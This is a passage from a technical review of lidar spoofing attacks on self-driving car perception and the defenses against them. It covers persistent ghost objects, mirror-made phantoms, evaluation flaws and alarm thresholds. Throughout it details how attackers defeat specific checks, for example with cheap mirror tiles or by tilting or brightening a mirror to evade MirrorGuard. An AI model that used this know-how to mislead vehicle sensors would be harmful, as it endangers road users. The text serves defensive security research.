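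The nuScenes recordings contain ordinary traffic, so some of ADoPT's false alarms may well come from newly visible objects. Cho and colleagues name occlusion as one cause of false alarms but don't report how many it caused. A single false alarm matters little if the vehicle only logs it, but if the software removes a real pedestrian from its detections, the vehicle loses a tenth of a second of warning, during which it travels 1.4 m at 50 km/h.

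### Ghosts that stay

A spoofed object builds up a history across sweeps as quickly as a real pedestrian does. ADoPT would flag the object in its first sweep, then accept it in the second after finding the same points nearby. 3D-TC2 would have the same difficulty once the spoofed points entered the images it uses to predict motion.

Kim and Kaur warn that 3D-TC2 may struggle with objects that barely move. A stationary ghost is as suspicious as any other when it first appears, but after that 3D-TC2 predicts only that it will stay where it is. An attacker can match that prediction by repeating the same points, which takes less control over the laser than moving a ghost along a believable path.

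The attacks in ADoPT's reported results lasted only one sweep, so those results don't cover ghosts that persist across sweeps. In *ATLAS*, Zhang and colleagues chose 32 sweeps, or about 3.2 seconds, as a duration that existing spoofing hardware can sustain. During the last 2.2 seconds of such an attack, the ghost would appear in all ten sweeps that ADoPT keeps in memory.

Motion can still expose the *ATLAS* ghosts that keep pace with the victim's car. On a straight road, such a ghost looks like a car driving at the same speed. If the victim turns, the ghost swings around with it. With the ghost at distance r and the victim turning at an angular speed ω, the ghost moves sideways at

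sideways speed = ω × r

If a ghost stays 17.5 m ahead of the victim's car while the car turns at 20° per second (0.35 radians per second), the ghost moves sideways at 6.1 m/s. If the victim drives at 10 m/s, the ghost travels at an angle of 31° to the direction it faces, which an ordinary car can't do without skidding. A ghost at a fixed place on the road doesn't move sideways like this, and a capable attacker could also move a ghost along a smooth path.

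*ATLAS* indicates that giving a detector several sweeps at once can make it more likely to accept an object that appears from nowhere. With 500 to 1,000 false points, the version of CenterPoint that combines four sweeps accepted more ghosts than the single-sweep version, both when the ghosts stayed at a fixed place (45% against 32%) and when they kept pace with the car (29% against 10%). The multi-sweep detectors were most easily fooled at the end of an attack, when the ghost appeared in every sweep they combined.

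These detectors combine sweeps to collect more points on each object, but an object's absence from earlier sweeps doesn't count as evidence against it. Their output also depends mostly on the current sweep. In a related test that deleted real cars from the scan, the four-sweep CenterPoint missed about 90% of the targets when all four sweeps were attacked, but about 15% when only the newest sweep was clean.

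The memory module that Zhang and colleagues added to PHiM predicts what one slice of a sweep should contain from other slices of the same sweep. It did not stop ghosts, but because it doesn't use earlier sweeps, we can infer little from its failure about checks that do.

Cho and colleagues propose deleting a ghost's points as soon as ADoPT flags them, so that a lasting ghost never enters the history and looks new in every sweep. This works only if ADoPT produces its result before the next sweep arrives. With a delay of 2.1 seconds, about 20 more sweeps containing the ghost would arrive before the result.

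Even a fast version would have to catch the ghost every time, since one miss puts its points into the history and gives it a past. ADoPT misses 2.8% of dense ghost cars. If each of 32 sweeps were an independent trial, the chance of at least one miss would be

1 − 0.972³² ≈ 60%

The true figure is probably lower, because a ghost that ADoPT catches once will look much the same in the next sweep.

Deleting flagged points also causes ADoPT to flag real people repeatedly. It would otherwise flag the pedestrian behind the van once and then accept them, but deletion keeps their points out of the history, so the pedestrian looks new in every later sweep. To avoid this, the program would have to stop deleting an object after a while, and it would then accept a persistent ghost too.

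Holding back new objects until several sweeps confirm them doesn't filter out the ghost either, because the ghost appears in every sweep. Waiting five sweeps also means that a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 m before reacting to a real pedestrian. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) applies such a wait only to points that appear behind a suspected mirror.

### Using hidden space to tell the pedestrian from the ghost

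The pedestrian emerges from space that the van was hiding, whereas a ghost on open road appears where rays passed freely a moment earlier. A program could therefore accept a new object if it is no farther from hidden space than such an object could have moved since the last sweep. For the running person, that distance is half a meter.

The table shows what three rules would do if each worked perfectly. The ghost appears on open road and stays there.

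| Rule | Pedestrian, first sweep | Pedestrian, second sweep | Ghost, first sweep | Ghost, second sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag clusters without past points | Flagged | Accepted | Flagged | Accepted |
| Flag them and delete them from the history | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Flag and delete them unless they are within reach of hidden space | Accepted | Accepted | Flagged | Flagged |

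Only the last rule treats both correctly. ADoPT does not include this rule, which needs a map of hidden space, but other driving software has such maps. *What You See is What You Get* (2019) describes how to build one to improve object detection. The method traces rays much as CARLO's slow test does and marks space as free, occupied or unknown. It then uses Bayesian filtering to combine many sweeps into one probability of occupancy for each place.

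Such maps usually store the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a place is occupied. Each sweep adds a fixed amount if a ray ended there and subtracts another fixed amount if a ray passed through. Suppose a hit adds 0.85, a pass subtracts 0.4, and every place starts at 0, a probability of 50%.

| | Open road | Space behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| After ten sweeps | −4.0 (1.8%) | 0 (50%) |
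| After one more sweep with a hit | −3.15 (4.1%) | 0.85 (70%) |

The same new points are much more believable behind the van than on open road. But older evidence loses weight in the map, and after five hits in a row the estimated probability that the ghost's location is occupied also rises above 50%. To keep a persistent ghost out, the program would have to leave flagged points out of the map.

The program would also have to allow for motion. A car moving at 10 m/s advances a meter into free space between sweeps, so an object in free space is suspicious only if nothing nearby could have moved there. The program would therefore miss a ghost beside a parked van, because the van could have moved into that space. Like Shadow-Catcher, it would also miss ghosts where a wet or dark surface returns no light, because such gaps also count as unknown space.

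Some trackers already use hidden space in deciding where new objects are likely to appear. Menezes and Campbell (2026), in *A Semantic and Occlusion-Aware GM-PHD Filter*, describe one that maintains a map of how many objects it expects in each area. Before each sweep, it raises the expected number in three kinds of places:

- Along the two sight lines that graze the left and right edges of each obstacle, at regular distances behind it.
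- On sidewalks and other areas from which road users tend to emerge, which a second neural network finds in the point cloud.
- At the edge of the sensor's view.

When a detection arrives, the filter gives it a weight that can serve as its probability of being real. In simplified form,

weight = p × e / (c + p × e)

where p is the chance that the detector reports an object that is there, e is the expected number of objects at that place, and c is the expected number of false detections there. Suppose p is 0.98, the value in Menezes and Campbell's simulation, and c is 0.005. If e is 0.02 beside the van and 0.0005 on open road, the pedestrian gets a weight of 0.80 and the ghost 0.09. The filter would start tracking the pedestrian at once and wait for more evidence about the ghost.

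Menezes and Campbell compared their filter with others in 100 simulated trials, each with six pedestrians who often disappeared behind cars and buildings. In every trial, their filter took less time on average to start a track after first detecting a pedestrian than a filter that expects new objects equally everywhere. On real KITTI recordings, their filter started tracks at least as quickly for 72% of objects.

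Another filter, which expects new objects wherever a detection has just appeared, was faster in most of the simulated trials. However, its precision fell sharply as the researchers added random false detections, while the new filter's precision stayed high. A tracker that accepts every new detection reacts soonest to a real pedestrian, but it also reacts to all the false ones. Accounting for hidden space keeps most of that speed with far fewer mistakes.

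Menezes and Campbell did not design their filter to stop spoofing. Random false detections are easier to reject than an attack because they rarely recur in the same place. If the ghost appears in the same place in the second sweep, the filter takes its weight of 0.09 from the first sweep, reduces it slightly for the chance that the object has left, and uses the result as the expected number of objects there. The same formula then gives a weight of about 0.95, so the filter delays this ghost by only one sweep.

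## Checking for phantoms made by mirrors

The checks described so far work because an attacker's laser can add only some of the points a real object would return, or can't give them a believable history. A mirror avoids both limits because it reflects the lidar's own pulses to a real object and back, so the sensor records a copy of that object in the wrong place. Bouferroum and colleagues call this copy a phantom. Their program, MirrorGuard, tests whether light could have reached the phantom in a straight line.

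### How a mirror makes a phantom

A pulse that hits a mirror bounces onto another surface and scatters there, and some of the light returns by the same route. The sensor measures only the total travel time, so it places a point straight ahead on the original ray, at

recorded distance = distance from sensor to mirror + distance from mirror to object

If a mirror is 4 m from the lidar and reflects a car door 4 m from the mirror, the lidar points appear 8 m from the lidar, 4 m behind the mirror. They form the door's mirror image.

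Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) carried out this attack in *Seeing is Deceiving* with about $60 worth of mirror tiles, each 30 cm square, on a board at the corner of an intersection. The tiles reflected the approaching car's own body, so that a phantom appeared in the path of its turn. The detector CenterPoint labeled the phantom a car with 65% confidence when the board held four tiles and 74% when it held six. Autoware, driving the test car at 8 km/h, stopped for the phantom in every successful attack. With the board at 30°, the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few meters, and the car braked abruptly.

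Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognizable pattern so they can reject light from other sources. This doesn't help against a mirror, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own light.

The other checks are also unlikely to detect a phantom made by a mirror. Rays reflected by the mirror stop at the real object, so none of them ends behind the phantom, and the mirror reflects the object's shadow too. The phantom's points have the right spacing for its recorded distance because the rays spread out along the whole path from the sensor to the mirror to the object. The phantom also moves smoothly from sweep to sweep.

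A mirror phantom has one geometric flaw, which is that it's visible only through the mirror. A board of six mirror tiles, 0.9 m wide and 4 m from the lidar, shows a strip at most 1.8 m wide at 8 m, and rays that pass beside the board still reach the road. In principle, CARLO could detect these rays if the object detector drew a full-sized car box around the strip. Bouferroum and colleagues rebuilt CARLO's test and tried it on 191 real phantoms. It flagged none with a tight box and two with a full-sized one. A simplified version of ADoPT also flagged none. Their version of Shadow-Catcher flagged 68% of the phantoms at one setting, but it also flagged every simulated genuine car at similar distances. Hau and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of only 6.9% for Shadow-Catcher, so the rebuilt program or the simulated scenes probably explain this result better than mirrors do.

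### Three tests of the light's path

MirrorGuard's first test is whether the ray to a point crosses the mirror. Put the sensor at the origin, and let p be the position of the recorded point, m the center of the board, and n the direction perpendicular to its surface. The ray crosses the board's plane at the position λp, where

λ = (m · n) / (p · n)

and the dots stand for the dot product. The point meets the crossing condition if λ is between 0 and 1, which puts the plane between the sensor and the point, and if λp is inside the board's outline.

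Suppose the board is 0.9 m wide and directly faces the sensor from 4 m away. For a point 8 m ahead and 0.6 m to the left, λ is 4 / 8 = 0.5, and the ray crosses the plane 0.3 m left of center, which is inside the board because it extends 0.45 m to each side. For a point 8 m ahead and 1.2 m to the left, the ray crosses 0.6 m from the center and misses the board.

The second test checks for points beyond the board. Because the board is opaque, a point beyond it on the same ray must come from a reflection. The calculation is nearly the same as for the first test, but the program now needs evidence that a solid board is there. It also has to allow for errors at the edges, where part of a beam may hit the board and the rest continue past it. MirrorGuard therefore evaluates points in groups. At least half of a group must lie beyond a suspected board, and no more than 19 m behind it.

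The third test concerns brightness. The light reflects off the mirror twice, once on the way out and once on the way back, and loses some of its power each time. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, then

brightness of the phantom ≈ ρ² × brightness of the reflected object

apart from smaller effects of angle and calibration. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light leaves 81% after two reflections, and one that reflects 50% leaves 25%.

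The real phantoms had 14% to 17% of the brightness of other surfaces at the same recorded distance. The mirror would have to reflect only about 40% of the light to cause this alone, which is unlikely for the silver-backed glass that Yahia and colleagues describe as highly reflective. Much of the darkness probably comes from the reflected car. Car paint that looks bright to the eye can be dark to a lidar, and even the phantom of a white parked car reached only 13.5% of the surrounding brightness. So the third test depends partly on what the mirror reflects, which the attacker can choose.

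### Why a test for bright points fails

Earlier work used high brightness as a sign of spoofing because points injected by a laser are often unnaturally bright. A detector that Park, Cho and colleagues published in 2024 flags an object if too many of its returns are bright. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, this detector misses mirror phantoms because they are dim.

A simple test scored each point by its brightness. A phantom point scored higher than a randomly chosen other point only 13% of the time, so the test did much worse than guessing. Scoring points by how dark they were compared with their surroundings raised this figure to 87.5%.

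Darkness isn't enough by itself. When set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary points, the darkness score caught 59% of the phantom points. A scan in these recordings has about 105,000 points, so a filter at that setting would delete around 5,000 real ones, many on dark surfaces such as asphalt. MirrorGuard avoids most of these mistakes by checking darkness only for things detected through a suspected board.

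### Finding the board and removing the points

The program doesn't know in advance where a mirror is. It processes each scan in five steps:

1. Remove the ground and group the remaining points into clusters.
2. Pick out clusters that could be boards. These have at least 80 points, are nearly flat and upright, and are 2 to 18 m away. For the main tests, a board must also be at least three times as bright as other surfaces at its distance.
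3. Look for clusters behind each board that have at least half of their points inside its outline in the front view.
4. Follow these clusters from scan to scan. The main rules confirm a phantom after at least four observations if it is dark enough, or if a combined score for its size, darkness, persistence and overlap with the board is high enough. Additional rules cover smaller and sparser clusters.
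5. Starting from the confirmed cluster, add neighboring points that are behind the board, at a similar distance and dark. Delete all of these points.

Looking for a bright board makes sense because the boards in the recordings were 4.4 to 13.4 times as bright as their surroundings. A clean mirror sends most of the light elsewhere, so much of this brightness may have come from the white board on which Yahia and colleagues mounted their tiles. A clean mirror without a visible backing could be harder to find.

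Four observations take several tenths of a second, so the program holds back the points in the suspect directions for half a second before deciding. It can then delete the phantom from scans it recorded before the confirmation. On average, it held back 4.9% of the points in a scan and passed on the rest without this delay. In the driving simulation, ordinary points reached Autoware 0.13 seconds after their scan and held points after 0.73 seconds. A car at 20 km/h would therefore travel 4.1 m before the planning software received the points from a real pedestrian seen past the edge of a suspected board.

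CARLO and Shadow-Catcher delete the detector's boxes, whereas MirrorGuard deletes individual points before the detector runs. The difference matters because Autoware also stops for obstacles that it can't classify. In the real recordings, CenterPoint labeled the phantom a car in only 13 of 216 scans, but with the largest board, Autoware's tracking software placed an unclassified obstacle in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans. MirrorGuard reduced that to one scan.

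### Results on real recordings

Bouferroum and colleagues tested the program on nine recordings from the original attack, which cover three board sizes and three angles. They labeled individual points by hand in 224 scans. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom's points, and 98.30% of the points it removed came from the mirror. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points. CenterPoint still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had found without the filter.

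To see what each test contributes, the researchers switched parts of the program on and off.

| Version of MirrorGuard | Phantom points removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a phantom by the crossing condition alone | 96.8% | 58.4% |
| Also requires an opaque board | 97.2% | 90.6% |
| Full program | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Full program without any darkness test | 89.2% | 97.8% |

The crossing condition finds nearly all of the phantom but produces too many false positives to use alone. Most of the gain in precision comes from the opacity test.

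All nine recordings come from one site and one lidar, with the car moving at about 8 km/h. MirrorGuard needs no training, but the researchers used known characteristics of this attack to set the limits for one of its additional rules. The result doesn't depend much on those limits, since the program still removed 94.1% of the phantom's points when both that rule and another for sparse clusters were left out.

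There is less evidence from ordinary traffic. In two public recordings of city driving, the program removed none of the 64,006 object-height points in the car's path, and the few points it removed elsewhere belonged to dark real objects. But these recordings contain only 459 scans, or about 46 seconds of driving. A developer would need many hours of driving data to learn how often the program removes points that belong to real objects.

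Neural networks trained on the recordings performed nearly as well as MirrorGuard in some respects. The best one, LMNet, removed 98.4% of the phantom points at 97.2% precision on average. When the researchers tested LMNet on board angles left out of its training, it removed 50% of the phantom points at the steepest and shallowest angles, while MirrorGuard removed 96.6%.

The complete program took 59 ms per scan on a server processor without a graphics card, and it finished processing 98.9% of scans before the next one arrived.

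### Driving tests in simulation

The researchers also added mirrors to CARLA, a driving simulator. MirrorGuard removed 98.65% of the phantom's points across 18 simulated drives and no points in 27 drives without an attack. These drives may have been somewhat too easy. The simulator multiplies the brightness of the reflected object by 0.14, but that number came from comparing real phantoms with their surroundings. If the reflected car was already darker than its surroundings, the simulation counts this darkness twice.

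In the closed-loop test, Autoware drove a simulated car around a corner with the mirror at 45° or 60°. The car stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it. In further drives at 45°, a second car followed the first and hit it from behind in all five drives without MirrorGuard and in none of the five with it. The first car was turning at about 2 m/s and usually stopped for less than a second, but the driver model for the second car took 1.75 seconds to react, so even a short stop caused a collision.

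MirrorGuard is less reliable at higher speeds because a faster car passes the mirror in fewer scans. At 30 km/h, the phantom appeared in four or five scans, and MirrorGuard removed at least 99.7% of its points. At 35 km/h, with the board at 45° or 60°, MirrorGuard missed the phantom in one of five drives at each angle, because it appeared in only three scans. Such a brief phantom may not matter much, since Autoware's tracker reported it at most once in each of these drives.

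### An attacker who knows every parameter

Bouferroum and colleagues publish all of the program's settings and consider an attacker who has read them. The darkness test is the obvious target, because an attacker could weaken it by reflecting something brighter. Since the white car had produced a dark phantom, the researchers raised the brightness of the phantom's points in software and also weakened the returns from the board.

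| Change | Phantom points removed, real recordings | Phantom points removed, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Phantom twice as bright | 89.3% | 81.6% |
| Much brighter phantom, darkness test off | 89.2% | 79.6% |
| Board half as bright | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| Three quarters of the board's points missing | 89.0% | – |

In ten closed-loop drives with the brighter phantom, the car did not stop. For even brighter phantoms, the researchers recommend running the program without the darkness test. Its results then stayed the same for phantoms up to 100 times the original brightness in the real recordings and up to 14 times in simulation. The developer has to choose this version in advance, and it leaves more of an ordinary phantom in the scan. This version still seems safer if attackers are a serious concern, because reflective tape on a parked car would probably make its phantom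 far brighter than paint does.

An attacker might also place a phantom beside a real object so that the program deletes both. In simulation, the program removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's, too few to hide either.

These tests change one property at a time and keep the board within the limits that the program expects. An attacker who knows the settings could try to exceed those limits. For example, the program ignores surfaces that lean more than about 17° from vertical, so an attacker could tilt the mirror further than that. This would shift the phantom up or down, and the attacker would have to find an arrangement that still puts it on the road. The researchers did not test this.

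MirrorGuard covers only a single bounce off one flat, fixed mirror, not curved mirrors, moving mirrors or chains of two mirrors. It also doesn't check for objects that a mirror hides, such as the traffic cone 4 m ahead that Yahia and colleagues made disappear from the scan at every mirror angle they tried.

Rain, fog, glass buildings and wet roads remain untested too. Glass is a particular concern for the opacity test because a pane can reflect some light and let the rest through. A real person behind the glass wall of a bus shelter is beyond a flat, upright surface, so the test could mistake them for a phantom. The brightness tests might prevent that mistake, but the version without the darkness test would have less evidence to use.

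## Comparing reported results

The same check can score very differently in different tests. Sun and colleagues reported that CARLO caught about 95% of the ghost cars in KITTI scans. When Cho and colleagues ran it on nuScenes, it flagged 48% of the scans with a ghost car and 47% of the scans without one. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* tested several earlier defenses, including CARLO, and reports that the best of them removed less than 30% of forged cars.

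The table gives Cho and colleagues' results for the two defenses they compared with ADoPT. They ran 3D-TC2 with two object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. Dense ghosts have up to 200 points and sparse ones up to 64.

| | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ghost car | 48.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Dense ghost cyclist | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.8% |
| Dense ghost pedestrian | 48.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% |
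| False positives, dense test | 47.2% | 20.7% | 19.6% |
| Sparse ghost car | 54.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% |
| False positives, sparse test | 47.9% | 16.6% | 16.3% |

The dense-ghost rates for 3D-TC2 are not independent evidence, because they match, to the decimal, the rates its developers published in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021), and the attacked scans also came from them. The false-positive rates are new, and more useful because the original paper gives none.

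### What the percentage counts

You and colleagues put one ghost pedestrian into each of 362 scans. SECOND reported 158 of these ghosts, and 3D-TC2 flagged 75 of the 158, which left 83. One can express this result in three ways:

- 3D-TC2 flagged 47% of the ghosts that the detector reported (75 of 158).
- It flagged the ghost in 21% of the attacked scans (75 of 362).
- The attack failed in 77% of the scans (all but 83 of 362).

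The first figure is the best measure of the check, and You and colleagues use it. The third, which *Exorcising ''Wraith''* plots, also counts ghosts that the detector had ignored as successes for the check.

You et al. compare unlike figures when they rank 3D-TC2's 98% above 94.5% for CARLO and 94% for Shadow-Catcher. The 94.5% is 100% minus CARLO's mean attack success rate of 5.5%. The 94% comes from a test with hand-labeled boxes and covers pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars. All three numbers may be correct, but they don't show which check is best.

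False positives also depend on the unit. If a check wrongly flags a share p of real objects, and a scan contains n of them, the share of clean scans with at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided the errors are independent. Shadow-Catcher's rate of 6.9% per object would become 51% per scan with ten objects in view. By the same formula, CARLO's 47% per scan would correspond to about 6% per object.

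Some of the flags CARLO raises on clean scans may be correct, because it also removes objects that the detector reported by mistake. These removals improve accuracy as Sun and colleagues measure it, but they count as false alarms in a test that counts flagged clean scans. In *Exorcising ''Wraith''*, about a fifth of the cars that PointPillars reported in clean KITTI scans were not real. If each scan had five reported cars, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, about two thirds of clean scans would have at least one false detection.

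The choice of unit also changes how CARLO's true-positive rates look. Cho and colleagues define a true alarm as an attacked scan that the check flags. The detectors reported fewer than 21% of the sparse ghosts, and CARLO can't flag a ghost that the detector doesn't report. Since it flagged 47.9% of clean scans anyway, catching every reported ghost would have raised its rate to at most

1 − 0.521 × 0.79 = 59%

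It reached 54.4%, which implies that it caught at least about 60% of the sparse ghosts it could have caught. That is still well below 95%, but far better than it looks in the table.

The detectors, however, reported nearly all of the dense ghosts, so a check that caught 95% of them should have flagged over 95% of the attacked scans. CARLO flagged 48.0% of attacked scans and 47.2% of clean ones, so the ghost cars barely changed how often it flagged a scan. The table may mix units, since 3D-TC2's figures count reported ghosts rather than scans. If CARLO's do too, it caught about half of the dense ghosts. In either case, the choice of unit alone can't explain why CARLO's figure is so far below 95%.

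### Sensor, boxes, object type and thresholds

KITTI's lidar has 64 beams and nuScenes' has 32, but their point counts differ by much more than a factor of two. The nuScenes sensor spaces its beams about 1.33° apart and takes a reading roughly every third of a degree as it turns. The rear of a car at 6 m should return about 3,270 points on the KITTI sensor but only about 540 on the nuScenes sensor. A ghost of 200 points blocks 6% of the rays on KITTI and 37% on nuScenes. If all the other rays end behind the box, the penetration ratio is 0.94 on KITTI and 0.63 on nuScenes. Road points inside the box reduce both ratios further.

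A sparse ghost of 64 points would still have a ratio of 0.88 on the nuScenes sensor. This fits the reported results, in which CARLO seems to have detected most sparse ghosts and few dense ones. The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has published CARLO's ratios for nuScenes.

CARLO's thresholds probably worsened its results further. Sun and colleagues fitted them to KITTI cars and to ghosts that blocked only a few percent of the rays. With the same thresholds on a sparser sensor, CARLO could accept a ghost that blocks a third of the rays. Cho and colleagues chose ADoPT's clustering limits to suit the nuScenes scans but don't report which thresholds they used for CARLO. If they kept the KITTI values, only ADoPT was tuned for nuScenes.

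Cho and colleagues themselves blame the boxes, which often fit badly or contain no object at all. Suppose rays cross 20% of a box that fits a real car exactly. The detector instead draws a larger box that contains the correct one, and rays cross all of the added space. If the correct box fills 70% of the larger one, the free-space ratio becomes

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 = 0.44

and if it fills only half, the ratio is 0.60. These are upper limits, since the car hides some of the added space. Sun and colleagues allowed for boxes with an overlap of 0.7 when they set their thresholds, so looser boxes can push a real car over the limit. Loose boxes explain false alarms better than missed ghosts, though, because a larger box on open road just contains more air.

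Hau et al. showed that CARLO struggles with pedestrians, but object type can't explain the contradiction because CARLO did no better with cars on nuScenes. Object type matters a great deal for 3D-TC2, which uses a network called MotionNet to predict which kind of object occupies each cell of an overhead map. 3D-TC2 flags a box if the most common prediction inside it differs from the detector's label. MotionNet's accuracy is about 77% for pedestrians and 19% for cyclists, according to You et al.

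A high detection rate means little without the false-positive rate for the same type of object, so the 95% detection rate for ghost cyclists should be interpreted cautiously. In clean scans, MotionNet predicted a cyclist in only 12 of the 989 cells inside nearby boxes that PointPillars had labeled as cyclists. A check that requires the two models to agree would therefore flag almost any cyclist, real or not.

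The number of scans can also be misleading. The 362 attacked scans come from ten short drives and are half a second apart, so many show nearly the same street and traffic, and the set amounts to far fewer than 362 independent trials. Cho and colleagues' sparse test is better on this point because its 355 attacked scans come from 150 drives.

### Was it the same algorithm?

*Exorcising ''Wraith''* also used KITTI, so the sensor can't explain its low figure. But the paper ran CARLO's fast and slow tests separately, each with fixed thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, whereas Sun and colleagues designed CARLO to combine the tests and fit the thresholds to data.

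Descriptions of the slow test also differ. CARLO traces each ray and counts the cells it crosses. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* describes the test as counting the cells that contain points and deleting an object if their share is above the threshold, which is nearly the opposite measure. A car's box holds about 690 of the original 0.25 m cubes, so under this version a ghost of 200 points could occupy at most 29% of them and would always pass. A real car would usually pass too, because its points lie on the visible surface, which takes up perhaps a fifth of the cubes.

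The test as described should thus have deleted almost nothing. Yet with the threshold at 0.6, PointPillars' average precision on clean scans fell from 72.34% to 67.92%, and its ordinary precision from 78.99% to 75.06%. Precision falls only if a check deletes a larger share of the real cars than of the false detections. The program also took almost 2.5 seconds per scan, five times as long as the fast test, which suggests that it was tracing rays rather than counting. The sentence in the paper may be wrong and the code right, or the researchers may have used a different cell size. Until someone repeats the test with the original procedure, its results are weak evidence about CARLO.

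The 30% figure comes from comparing defenses that reduce ordinary accuracy by similar amounts, a condition the paper's abstract leaves out. In some cases, a generic filter that removes points unusually far from their neighbors stopped slightly more attacks than the local objectness predictor, but it lowered the detector's accuracy. So 30% is not the highest result that an earlier defense achieved.

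CARLO's original result is still credible for ghost cars at 5 to 8 m on a dense sensor, since the version that Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt also worked well under those conditions. The original result is a poor guide to how CARLO would perform on a 32-beam lidar with thresholds taken from another setup.

### Adding ghosts to recorded scans

Almost all of these figures come from spoofed objects that researchers added to recordings in software. The program must then delete the real point on every ray that has a false one, because a lidar in single-return mode records only one point per ray.

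If the program skips the deletion, the scan contains evidence against the ghost that a real attack would have erased. Suppose N rays aimed at the box would all end behind it, and the attacker puts false points on k of them. The correct penetration ratio is

(N − k) / N

but without deletion it is

N / (N + k)

The table shows both for 2,000 rays.

| False points | Correct ratio | Ratio without deletion |
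|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1,500 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The mistake hardly matters for the small ghosts of 2020, but it determines the result for ghosts that newer hardware might produce. A ghost that covers every ray should pass the penetration test, but in the faulty scan half of the points are still behind it. The free-space test is affected even more, because the line from the sensor to each leftover point runs straight through the ghost. The ratio stays close to 1 however many points the ghost has.

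Shadow scores are wrong in the same direction. A false point 10 cm above the road and 6 m away replaces a road point at about 6.4 m, just behind the ghost, where Shadow-Catcher gives points the most weight. If these road points are not deleted, the score is too high. The error is greatest for pedestrians, since 200 false points can cover almost half of the rays that a nearby person would block. Clearing the entire area behind the ghost, including rays that have no false point, would cause the opposite error. It would give the ghost a perfect shadow and make the check look worse than it is.

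Even a careful simulation leaves out the errors of a real attack. Even in the laboratory, Sun and colleagues could control the distance of the points their laser produced only to within about 10 cm. For mirror attacks, Bouferroum and colleagues trained existing neural networks on simulated phantoms and ran them on real recordings, where the networks removed far more genuine points than phantom ones.

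### A protocol for a fair test

A test that avoids these problems would have six parts:

1. Use the lidar model that the vehicle will carry, and a second one with a different number of beams. Fit the thresholds of every defense to each sensor, on scans that play no part in the final test.
2. Add ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists, with point counts from 60 up to the most that current hardware can deliver. Let some of them last for several seconds.
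3. Place them at distances from 5 to 30 m and report each distance separately.
4. Run the check on the detector's own boxes. Publish the number of attacked scans, ghosts reported, ghosts flagged, real objects checked and real objects flagged, so that readers can calculate any rate they need.
5. Run the check on many hours of ordinary driving without attacks. If it makes no mistakes in T hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / T per hour, at 95% confidence.
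6. Repeat part of the test with recordings of a real laser or mirror attack on a moving car.

No published defense meets all six. The table shows how the main attack tests compare.

| Defense | Lidar data | Ghost types | Distance | Boxes | False positives counted by | Real attack recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | KITTI | Cars | 5–8 m | Detector's | Flagged box | No |
| Shadow-Catcher | KITTI | Cars, pedestrians, cyclists | 5–8 m | Human-labeled | Object | No |
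| 3D-TC2 | nuScenes | Cars, pedestrians, cyclists | 5–8 m | Detector's | Not given separately | No |
| Local objectness predictor | KITTI | Cars | 5–10 m | Detector's | Not given separately | No |
| ADoPT | nuScenes | Cars, pedestrians, cyclists | 5–8 m | None needed | Scan | No |
| MirrorGuard | One lidar, one site | Cars | Varies as the car approaches | None needed | Point | Yes |

Shadow-Catcher and ADoPT set their thresholds on the same scans they used to calculate their reported rates, so their thresholds are less sound than CARLO's. For every defense, the weakest evidence comes from driving without an attack. For MirrorGuard and 3D-TC2, the recordings of ordinary traffic last less than four minutes each.

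## Setting thresholds and deciding what the vehicle does

A driverless car may never encounter a spoofing attack, but it passes real cars and people all day. Nearly every flag a check raises on the road will therefore be a false alarm, and developers have to choose the threshold and the vehicle's response accordingly.

If Shadow-Catcher checks ten real objects on each of ten lidar sweeps a second, it makes 360,000 checks an hour. Its false-positive rate of 6.9% would then produce about seven false flags a second, or 25,000 an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require a false-positive rate of 1 in 360,000, which a stricter threshold alone won't achieve without letting most spoofed objects through.

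### Requiring several sweeps to agree

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when a check flags the same object several times in a row. If errors in different sweeps were independent, the chance of k false flags in a row would be 0.069ᵏ, which shrinks quickly as k grows. The table compares this with a case where a falsely flagged object has a 90% chance of being falsely flagged again in the next sweep. The 90% is made up for illustration. The second-to-last column gives the chance of catching a ghost in all k sweeps, assuming an independent 94% chance in each sweep. The last column gives the distance a car travels at 50 km/h between the first flag and the last.

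| Flags needed in a row | False decisions, independent errors | False decisions, 90% recur | Ghosts caught | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 per second | 6.9 per second | 94% | 0 m |
| 2 | One every 2 seconds | 6.2 per second | 88% | 1.4 m |
| 3 | One every 30 seconds | 5.6 per second | 83% | 2.8 m |
| 4 | One every 7 minutes | 5.0 per second | 78% | 4.2 m |
| 5 | One every 1.8 hours | 4.5 per second | 73% | 5.6 m |

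The third column is probably closer to reality, because the conditions that cause false alarms can last for many sweeps. The real objects that Shadow-Catcher flagged had something larger behind them, and a person who walks along a 20 m wall at 1.4 m/s stays in front of it for 14 seconds, or 140 sweeps. A dark coat or a car's large windows also stay the same from one sweep to the next.

Missed ghosts recur for the same reason. A ghost on a patch of road that returns no points will pass the shadow check every time. If errors were independent, a softer rule, such as requiring three flags in five sweeps, would catch 99.8% of ghosts and flag 0.3% of real objects. Neither figure would hold on a real street, because errors there are not independent.

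A developer should record both how many false flags occur and how long they last. Combining two checks may help more than repeating one if the two fail for different reasons. For example, the wall behind a pedestrian affects the shadow check but not the number of points on the pedestrian.

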